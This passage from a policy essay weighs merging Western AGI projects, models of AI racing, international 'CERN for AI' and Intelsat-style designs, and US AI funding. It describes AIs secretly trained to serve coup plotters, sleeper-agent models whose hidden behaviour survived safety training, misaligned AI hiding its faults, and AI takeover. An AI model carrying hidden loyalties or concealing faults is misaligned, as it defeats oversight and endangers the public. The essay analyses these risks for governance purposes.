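The argument also applies to private companies. A foreign government would care much more about how close an American company was to superintelligence than about who had paid for it. State funding makes the problem worse mainly when the state announces that it intends to win, as the Commission wanted it to. Hammond's project would have a gentler purpose, but foreign governments might not believe that, since the most powerful models would sit in top-secret data centres that no foreigner could inspect. Cutting those data centres off from outside networks would make hacking harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet computer worm got into an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick, and damaged its centrifuges.

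### What the US government has paid for

Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. The order described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which descends from the wartime project, leads the mission.

The mission had no defined budget until July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced $5 billion. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion may therefore be money that scientists would otherwise have received for other work. Agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White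 House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. This brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the larger awards pays for a simulation of a fusion device. Others will help scientists design enzymes, find underground heat for power stations, extract rare-earth metals and run particle accelerators.

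The "super intelligence" in that title is only a new name for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page now describes an investment of more than $700 million a year in "SI", which covers ordinary AI research and training for students. None of these agencies is announcing a plan to build a superintelligence in the usual sense.

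None of the $5 billion can be identified as money for making advanced AI safe. The White House listed its uses as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, and at least nine of the 12 larger awards in October apply AI to some other science. A few of the 297 projects may still produce something useful for safety, and the government has paid for safety research elsewhere. In 2023, for example, the NSF announced $10.9 million for work on safe AI systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner, which is about 0.2 percent of $5 billion.

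The Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project apart from the department that runs it. Its budget is about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's, adjusted for inflation, and it spreads the work over hundreds of teams with different goals, many at universities. Nobody has Groves's power to move staff from a failing approach to a better one, though political control over grants may be growing. Kovac also reported on a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. Thousands of scientists objected. Kratsios defended the rule, saying that too few applicants now proposed groundbreaking ideas.

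The government's other new body, the Super Intelligence Force, has a clearer chain of command but builds nothing. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force on 4 October 2026. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is supposed to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead, but has no announced research budget. Unlike Groves, who could give orders, Clayton first has to reconcile what Curi (2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

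Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its findings should appear around February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force has also told AI companies to report incidents in which their models go rogue. This is a small part of the coordination Hammond wanted. He would have compelled the companies to cooperate, but the agreement they signed at the White House shortly before Trump created the force is voluntary and leaves them largely to police themselves.

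Clayton's other job, overseeing the intelligence agencies, could be more useful. It puts him in an unusually good position to find out whether China is rushing to build AGI before anyone in Washington decides to race it. But those agencies sometimes get such questions wrong. The CIA was one of the sources of the missile estimates that misled Ellsberg.

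## One Western project or several

The programme the US-China Commission recommended would have paid several companies to race towards AGI. A government that wanted more control could merge those companies, or close all but the leading one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether it should. They called the paper a rough research note. Forethought, a small organisation that studies how people should prepare for very advanced AI, published it.

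The note is about a centralised project for the whole of the West. Hadshar and Davidson mostly used "Western" to mean American, because they expected AGI to arrive too soon for any other Western country to be a serious contender. They asked how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power, and security against theft.

### Racing between Western companies

A single Western project would have no Western rival to rush it into neglecting safety. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and a government could restrain companies through regulation without merging them.

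Competition can also reward safety. A company might look for faults in a rival's AI, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one. This works only if customers can tell which AI is safer and care enough to switch. In 2025 a critic of the note pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted somewhat against the argument.

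### Racing with China

A country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken when its AI becomes dangerous. A merged project would have the chips of every American company, so it might progress faster and build a longer lead, which could reduce racing later.

But China might respond by speeding up. Suppose American companies are 24 months from superhuman AI and China is 30 months away. If a merger cuts the American time to 20 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 10. If China then merges its own projects and cuts its time to 24 months, the lead shrinks to 4. These numbers are invented, but Hadshar and Davidson do expect a merger to make China hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

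China might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. And an American government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody can be sure whether a merger would lead to more or less racing with China, but they guess it would lead to more.

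A merger could even slow the United States down, Xavier O'Rourke argued in the comments under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a forum version of the note. A project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs, and at least one of several competing companies will probably make them well. If five projects varied at random in how well they were run, the best would on average be better run than 83 percent of such projects, while a single project would on average be in the middle. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but thought that enough extra computing power might outweigh the advantage of having several projects.

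Another commenter gave the example of fusion power, saying that supporters of one very expensive type of reactor won most of the government money for about half a century, and that better designs may have gone undiscovered. Someone else replied that fusion had needed better magnets and materials, and that the field had probably centralised because the problem was hard. The example is inconclusive, but it shows how a merger could stop people from trying other methods, including safer ones.

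Slower progress might be a reason to merge, since it would give alignment researchers more time, but bureaucracy would slow them down too.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could push teams into taking risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Their model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
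- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and any disaster at 0. If µ is large, skill mostly determines which team wins, so a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

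The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

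s = µ / (en).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent and each team has a 25 percent chance of building a successful AI. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a 50 percent chance of success, with no risk of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent.

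How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose it leads the runner-up by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and it would, because a small chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could catch up only by giving up safety altogether.

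The table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the risk here, and teams are safest when they are ignorant. But if µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

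The model seems to support merging, but the risk depends on the enmity between teams as well as their number. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company do not know their own or each other's capabilities. With an enmity of 0.3, the risk is 44 percent. If the American companies merge and the two remaining projects become complete enemies, the risk rises to 50 percent. If they merge and enmity rises only to 0.5, the risk falls to zero. A merger could therefore raise the risk if it turned commercial rivals into national enemies.

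*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model simplifies by having each team choose its safety only once and by assuming a disaster hurts every team equally. The model also leaves out regulators, safety research that teams might share, and anything a successful winner might do with its power. For the question of merging, the largest gap is its treatment of a single team. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so the risk would be zero. But if Holden Karnofsky was right that even a carefully checked AI would probably cause a disaster, a monopoly could be very dangerous even without a race.

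*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer, even bleaker model of racing, in which the players launch early no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. This makes some sense if a rival's disaster would hit everyone, because a player who waits loses the prize without becoming much safer.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more money and computing power than any one company has now. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice its misconduct and a reason to expose it. The project would probably also work more closely with the government, because it could have most of the president's attention, which several companies have to share.

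Everyone else might also have less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to offer good models at reasonable prices. A monopoly would still want to make money, as one commenter pointed out, but it could sell an old model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of AI powerful enough to change how people live, so those without access could lose much of their influence.

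A well-designed project could avoid some of this. The government might let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, publish what the models can do, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But these measures would depend on the government's continued support. Officials could drop a sharing rule as soon as it became inconvenient, whereas a company in a competitive market shares its AI because it would lose money if it didn't. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect power to become more concentrated, by a little or a lot depending on the project's design and on how much power the leading company would have gained anyway.

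### How AI could make a coup easier

People who want to seize power have always needed a lot of help. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Employees can also refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, but the threat would have been empty if AIs could have done their jobs.

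In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden explained how advanced AI could remove this protection. A coup might happen like this:

1. A government and its army replace more and more people with AIs because the AIs are cheaper and better. Each person they replace is someone who could have refused an order or warned the public.
2. A head of state openly orders that the AIs obey only him. Or the head of an AI project secretly trains them to serve her, and they behave normally until they are in important positions. If developers also use these AIs to build the next generation, the AIs could pass the secret loyalty on.
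3. A few insiders keep the most capable AI to themselves. They run a huge number of copies to plan strategy, develop weapons, break into computers and persuade people, while their opponents have nothing comparable.
4. The insiders use these abilities to disable their opponents, or the AIs in the army follow their orders. They no longer need thousands of people to cooperate.

A plotter wouldn't need every part of this. Someone with exclusive access to an AI with superhuman hacking ability might take control of an army's weapons without having trained them to be loyal. But an army that still relied on human soldiers would be much harder to use, so the danger depends heavily on how many jobs AIs have taken over.

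Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models with hidden behaviour, and standard safety training didn't remove it. This is some evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible. A loyalty that survived years of use in an army would be harder to build, but a superhuman AI might help build it.

A merger would make several steps easier. It would leave no other Western project to match the insiders' AI or supply the army with an alternative, and fewer independent experts to look for secret loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson concede that fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

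Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, even when the developer's own executives ask. They also want outsiders to inspect the models for secret loyalties, and developers to share their most powerful systems with several groups, including people who oversee the government, so that no insider has exclusive access. They say governments should set rules for how officials may use advanced AI, and should buy AI for the armed forces and other critical work from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's AIs joined a coup, AIs from the others might be able to stop them.

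The last safeguard is the most reassuring because it doesn't depend on anyone finding a well-hidden fault, but a fully merged project would make it impossible. Training an AI to refuse illegal orders creates a different problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as illegal, and an AI that wrongly disobeyed its commanders could itself be dangerous.

### Security against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without paying to train it. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend than several separate ones, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that a national project may be the most secure kind, because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and computers.

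One of Hadshar and Davidson's critics gave a simple calculation. Suppose hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from a merged project. If three separate companies had equally good security, and the hackers divided their effort so that the chance against each fell to 33 percent, the hackers would still have a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one model. This assumes the three attempts are independent and one stolen model is as bad as another. It also leaves out how much harder China might try if it thought the United States had put everything into a single project to dominate China.

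Such attacks might come before the project had time to prepare. A merged project could also have more people and buildings to protect. Hadshar imagined a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each. Any of the extra 700 people could be a spy. Hadshar also thought the government could protect two to five projects well if it wanted to, so the question was whether their security would be good enough, even if a single project's would be better.

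Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of a merger on theft is unclear. They think a merger is more likely to stop terrorists and other weak groups, who would struggle against better defences, than to stop China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive.

### Training AGI in secret

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy. A merged national project would have even more reason to be secretive. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader and a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that AI companies usually had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, while they used it to build something even more capable.

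Only a few dozen people might then have to work out whether the AI was safe. Company leaders and some officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the leaders to tell the president, even if their motives were bad, because otherwise an employee could report them and the government might shut the project down. If the president already knew, he might treat the employee as a traitor. A president who lacked technical knowledge would want advice, but each expert he consulted would be one more person who could leak.

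Kokotajlo thought this small group would most likely build a misaligned superhuman AI and believe it was aligned. The group would be working quickly, with poor ways of measuring the AI's goals, and some faults would make the AI try to hide them. If the group did get alignment right, it would have unprecedented power over everyone else. Even decent people might misuse this power, for example to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way.

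He had once thought that openness was bad because it would intensify the race and help a careless or aggressive competitor win, and that the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first. He changed his mind because he now expected rivals to race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and because he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He also expected the Chinese government to discover the project even if the American public did not, just as Soviet spies had discovered the Manhattan Project.

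Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish their weights. He proposes that they:

- promise not to train AGI in secret
- publish the test scores of their best internal models once those models reach a certain level
- let at least ten thousand outside researchers study every model they use internally, under close monitoring
- publish and update a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public
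- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the AI. By comparison, Anthropic's arrangement with METR covers six evaluators. Company leaders and officials would still make the final decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

The race model gives some reason for caution about openness. If µ is 3 and two teams have an enmity of 1, the risk is about 15 percent when they know only their own capability and 30 percent when they know each other's. Publishing test scores could raise the risk in this way, especially among American companies, which are probably worse at spying on one another than China is at spying on them. But at lower enmity, openness can reduce the risk, as it does in the table. Kokotajlo concedes that some dangerous people would learn about AI's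 abilities sooner under his plan, but he thinks the benefits are worth it.

He is more persuasive about safety cases than about scores. A safety case can help critics find a mistake while giving a rival little information about how to train a better model. But it would be much less useful if the company had to remove the technical details critics needed.

### Is a merger a bad idea?

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and that nobody should be very confident in merging the projects. Their best guess is that merging would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They don't expect merging to make AI much less likely to escape human control, or to make the United States much more likely to reach AGI before China, since China would respond. They also think regulation could deal with the worst racing between American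 companies.

Some people want to merge Western AI projects early because they expect a merger anyway and think good planning would make it safer. Hadshar and Davidson agree that good planning would help but doubt that a merger is coming. Training costs may drive out all but a few companies, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for at least two. The leading company might gain a decisive strategic advantage by using AI to improve AI. To prevent this, the government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Officials could also protect national security through contracts and partnerships, as they do with private arms manufacturers.

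So far, the government hasn't come close to a merger. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would need someone else's legal powers to impose a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly warns that a careless or insecure national project could do more damage to national security than today's arrangement. This advice is less decisive than a yes or no, but it may be more useful to officials, who are unlikely to get to choose between an ideal monopoly and ideal competition.

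### What if AI itself takes control?

Critics say that Hadshar and Davidson worry too little about AI taking over. The pair put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and admit that they haven't modelled how this affects their conclusion. A government can only misuse an AI that it controls, so if people are likely to lose control of AI altogether, it matters much less who would have held power over it.

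Whether a merger is a good idea can depend on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging would reduce the chance of a takeover by a fifth and raise the chance of a dictatorship from 5 percent to 10. If a takeover is 10 percent likely without a merger, merging lowers that chance by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a dictatorship by 5. If a takeover is 50 percent likely, merging lowers that chance by 10 points and still raises the chance of a dictatorship by only 5. Someone who thought the two disasters equally bad would oppose merging in the first case and support it in the second.

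One commenter argued that several projects would be dangerous even if they didn't race, because any new AGI could be deadly. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that destroys humanity, one project carries a 5 percent risk and five carry about 23 percent. The commenter thought that good AIs couldn't reliably protect people from a bad one, because killing or threatening people is easier than defending them. On this view, the safest course would be a tightly controlled project that built as few AGIs as possible.

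Davidson replied that one responsible company could also save everyone. It might solve alignment and share the solution, or prove that standard training methods produce AIs that seek power, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. He preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable research to competitors. Davidson accepted that the balance could reverse once AI became superhuman. He later wrote that he had become more worried about racing, and that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

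The urn calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging if all the projects use similar methods. The same hidden fault might then appear in every company's AI, so the total risk from five projects would be much closer to the risk from one. But similar methods would also make it less likely that, as Davidson hopes, one project will find a solution the others have missed.

Another critic would rather have almost any group of people in charge than have humanity lose control to AI. Hadshar answered that this was not obvious, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The two dangers also overlap, because people who used AIs to carry out a coup would have to trust them with weapons and government offices, and might be unable to take either back.

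People can fear an AI takeover without supporting a merger of Western projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that an American national project would have to keep control of its AI and avoid an authoritarian power grab. It recommends instead that countries prepare a global "Off Switch" and halt dangerous AI development.

### One project that trains, many companies that sell

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise that might have some of the benefits of a merger without concentrating power as much. One project would do all the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. The government would forbid it to do almost anything else.

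| | The training project | More than five private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Train the base models | Adapt the models and build products |
| Safety work | Test for catastrophic dangers | Test each particular use |
| Selling AI to the public | Forbidden | Allowed, in competition with one another |

The project would have to give the companies access to models nearly as good as its best one. It couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public or use its AI to lobby politicians or influence public opinion. No Western rival could train a larger base model, so the project would have less reason to hurry. Customers could still choose among several suppliers.

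The project's own staff would still see each new model first. They would also need to train AI research assistants for their work, and these are among the most useful tools for anyone who wants to get further ahead. Inspectors would therefore have to watch how the staff used their own AI as well as what the project sold. If someone hid a secret loyalty in a base model, every company that adapted the model might pass the loyalty on to its customers. An army that bought AI from five of these companies would then have much less protection than it appeared.

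It would also be hard to decide where training ends and adaptation begins. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training to make models better at reasoning and carrying out long tasks. The private companies might race at that stage if they could do this without limits, but they would have less to compete over if only the project could do it. The government would also have to decide who holds the weights. Giving them to five companies would create five more places to steal them from, while keeping them in the project's data centres would let its managers cut off any company they disliked.

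Hadshar and Davidson offer an alternative that keeps several training projects but requires a central body to approve each attempt to train a significantly more capable model. One critic thought this was still centralisation, because a single authority would decide who could train what. The authority would be powerful, but it could refuse permission without having an advanced AI of its own, so its officials would find it harder to stage a coup than the managers of a merged project would.

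## A joint international project

A merged American project could leave one president or one chief executive in charge of superintelligence. Some supporters of a single, well-funded project would therefore divide control of it among several countries. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, though they mean very different things by the term.

### How CERN works

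CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but budgets need approval from two-thirds of the members voting. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

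According to CERN, its 25 members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026. Germany's share is 20.4 percent, Britain's is 15.1 percent and Estonia's is 0.2 percent. The 13 smallest contributors pay 12.5 percent between them, yet they could outvote the other 12. In practice the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Finance Committee, which advises the Council, also gives some weight to how much members pay. When it considered CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), a recommendation needed support from members who pay at least 51 percent of contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay 58 percent, so together they could have blocked it.

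Rich states can accept equal votes at CERN partly because they lose little when a vote goes against them. A new particle accelerator doesn't change the military balance between them. An AGI project would also have to abandon CERN's rule that results be published, or anyone with enough chips could copy them. CERN shows that countries can jointly fund expensive science for 70 years, but it has never had to control a dangerous technology.

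### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Some people want shared computers for academics, who can't afford to train large models. Companies would carry on building AGI as before.

Others want countries to do safety research together. *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that the United States, China, Europe, Britain, Japan and India fund work on a theory of intelligence and on international rules. A board of respected scientists would run the project, and the governments would have no authority over it. Countries and companies that joined early would be the first to use its discoveries. The post describes its own plan as naive and full of holes. One hole is that a theory of intelligence would probably help people build intelligent systems, and the plan would give it first to the governments most likely to race to build them.

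The most ambitious version is an international body with the sole right to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill has written the most detailed design for one.

*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, falls somewhere in between. Its laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and train large models itself, aiming eventually to work on the most advanced models in the world. It would have no power to stop others from building such models. Some of its directors would fund outside teams, as the American defence agency DARPA does, while permanent staff did the work that needed secrecy. The member countries, initially European states and trusted partners such as Canada, would have final control.

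This laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, or roughly eight times CERN's budget each year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend as much on equipment in about three weeks. The Centre for Future Generations answers that the richest competitor doesn't always win, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with comparatively little money. DeepSeek is good evidence that a newcomer can catch up cheaply, but weaker evidence that one can get far enough ahead to influence how everyone else builds AI.

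### Europe's plan in 2026

Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, while seeking a second term as European Commission president. The Commission is delivering it as RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which links existing facilities across the continent and has no central laboratory, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) put the pilot's budget at €107 million, about 0.3 percent of what the think tank wanted. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission invited scientists to apply for its advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

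RAISE is mostly shared computing and grants for academics. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without more focus RAISE could end up "everything and nothing at once", and called for a central laboratory alongside the network.

The EU has separate programmes for building models. In February the Commission announced a competition to fund one project that would train a European frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body responsible for those computers. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven huge data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the plan was worth €30 billion, but that funders had committed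 only about €1 billion and the chips would still be American.

None of these programmes gives Europe any control over the companies that build the most advanced AI. European governments would probably have to make a deal with the United States to get it.

### Intelsat

MacAskill's model for such a deal is Intelsat, a consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar told its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

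In the early 1960s the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone. The telephone company AT&T was already planning one, but most of its traffic was between America and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poor countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to reach those countries and win a victory over the Soviet Union in space. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with foreign partners. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement to form Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

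The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (printed in the UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a share of the votes equal to its share of the costs. Negotiators based these shares on estimates of how much each country would use the satellites. The United States got 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system.

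The United States therefore had enough votes to settle ordinary matters. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points in addition to the largest member's share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, several of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra points, so Europe could delay them but not block them. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes in total, which would have cut the American share to about 50.6 percent, still a majority.

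The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. They expected to have better technology, and so more bargaining power, by the time they negotiated a permanent one. It took effect in February 1973 as the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, later published in the United Nations Treaty Series. No board member could now cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. A proposal could pass in either of two ways:

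- At least four board members with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
- All but three board members supported it, however few votes they had.

With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still stop a proposal from getting two-thirds. But the other members could pass the proposal without it unless it had three allies on the board.

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's reason for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

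The United States, the strongest member, gave up control roughly when it had promised to, which is encouraging. But it expected to lose its lead in satellites anyway. If AI can improve AI, the leading country might expect its lead to grow, in which case it would have much less reason to share power later. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this problem, and also that AGI would have far more military importance. However, the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines that nobody else can currently supply.

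### MacAskill's design

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

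| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Countries would vote according to their shares, while companies would get profits but no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

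The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban other frontier training runs unless the project approved them. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the project would be worth it because, with a long lead, it could stop for months at the most dangerous points.

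He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe $520 billion of that and the other eight together would owe $150 billion. He admits that it might be hard to get governments to invest so much.

To stop the United States from taking over, MacAskill would put half the data centres in other founding countries and give every founder access to switches that shut them all down. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the key among the founders. Cryptographers can split a key into nine parts so that any six unlock a file but any five reveal nothing about it.

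These safeguards have limits. Running a model requires decrypting it, and whoever controls the data centre where it runs might then make a copy. If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down American data centres during a dispute. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not agree to this. He also mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

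### When one member can block or dictate

A member can dictate a decision if its own votes are enough to pass it. It can block a decision if the other members' combined votes are not enough to pass it. Suppose country A has 52 percent of the votes, B 18, C 14, D 10 and E 6.

| Rule | Can A dictate? | Can A block? | Whose support does A need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | Yes | Yes | Nobody's |
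| Two-thirds of the votes | No | Yes | B's, or any two others' |
| Two-thirds of the votes and of the members | No | Yes | Any three others' |
| Two-thirds of the votes, with A capped at 40% | No | Yes | B's and one other's, or C's and D's |

In the last row, the other four countries divide A's extra 12 points equally, as in Intelsat's permanent agreement. A still has a veto, because the others have only 60 percent of the votes. To remove the veto, they would have to cut A's votes to one-third or less, or let a large enough majority of members pass a decision without A, as Intelsat did.

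In MacAskill's project, the United States would be in A's position. It could make ordinary decisions alone and block major ones. It might also have enough votes to pass major ones, depending on how the treaty counted company shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It would then need only the support of five other founders, a requirement that is in MacAskill's main proposal but not in the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. MacAskill probably means to count every share, since he writes that the United States would get 52 percent of the votes, but the treaty would need to make that clear.

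A lot also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft's list covers the release of a model, but not how the project's staff may use it before then. The United States could decide this alone unless the project's safety policy covered it. This matters because a small group with exclusive use of an unreleased model could be very dangerous.

### Could the project become a world government?

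Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world without having planned to:

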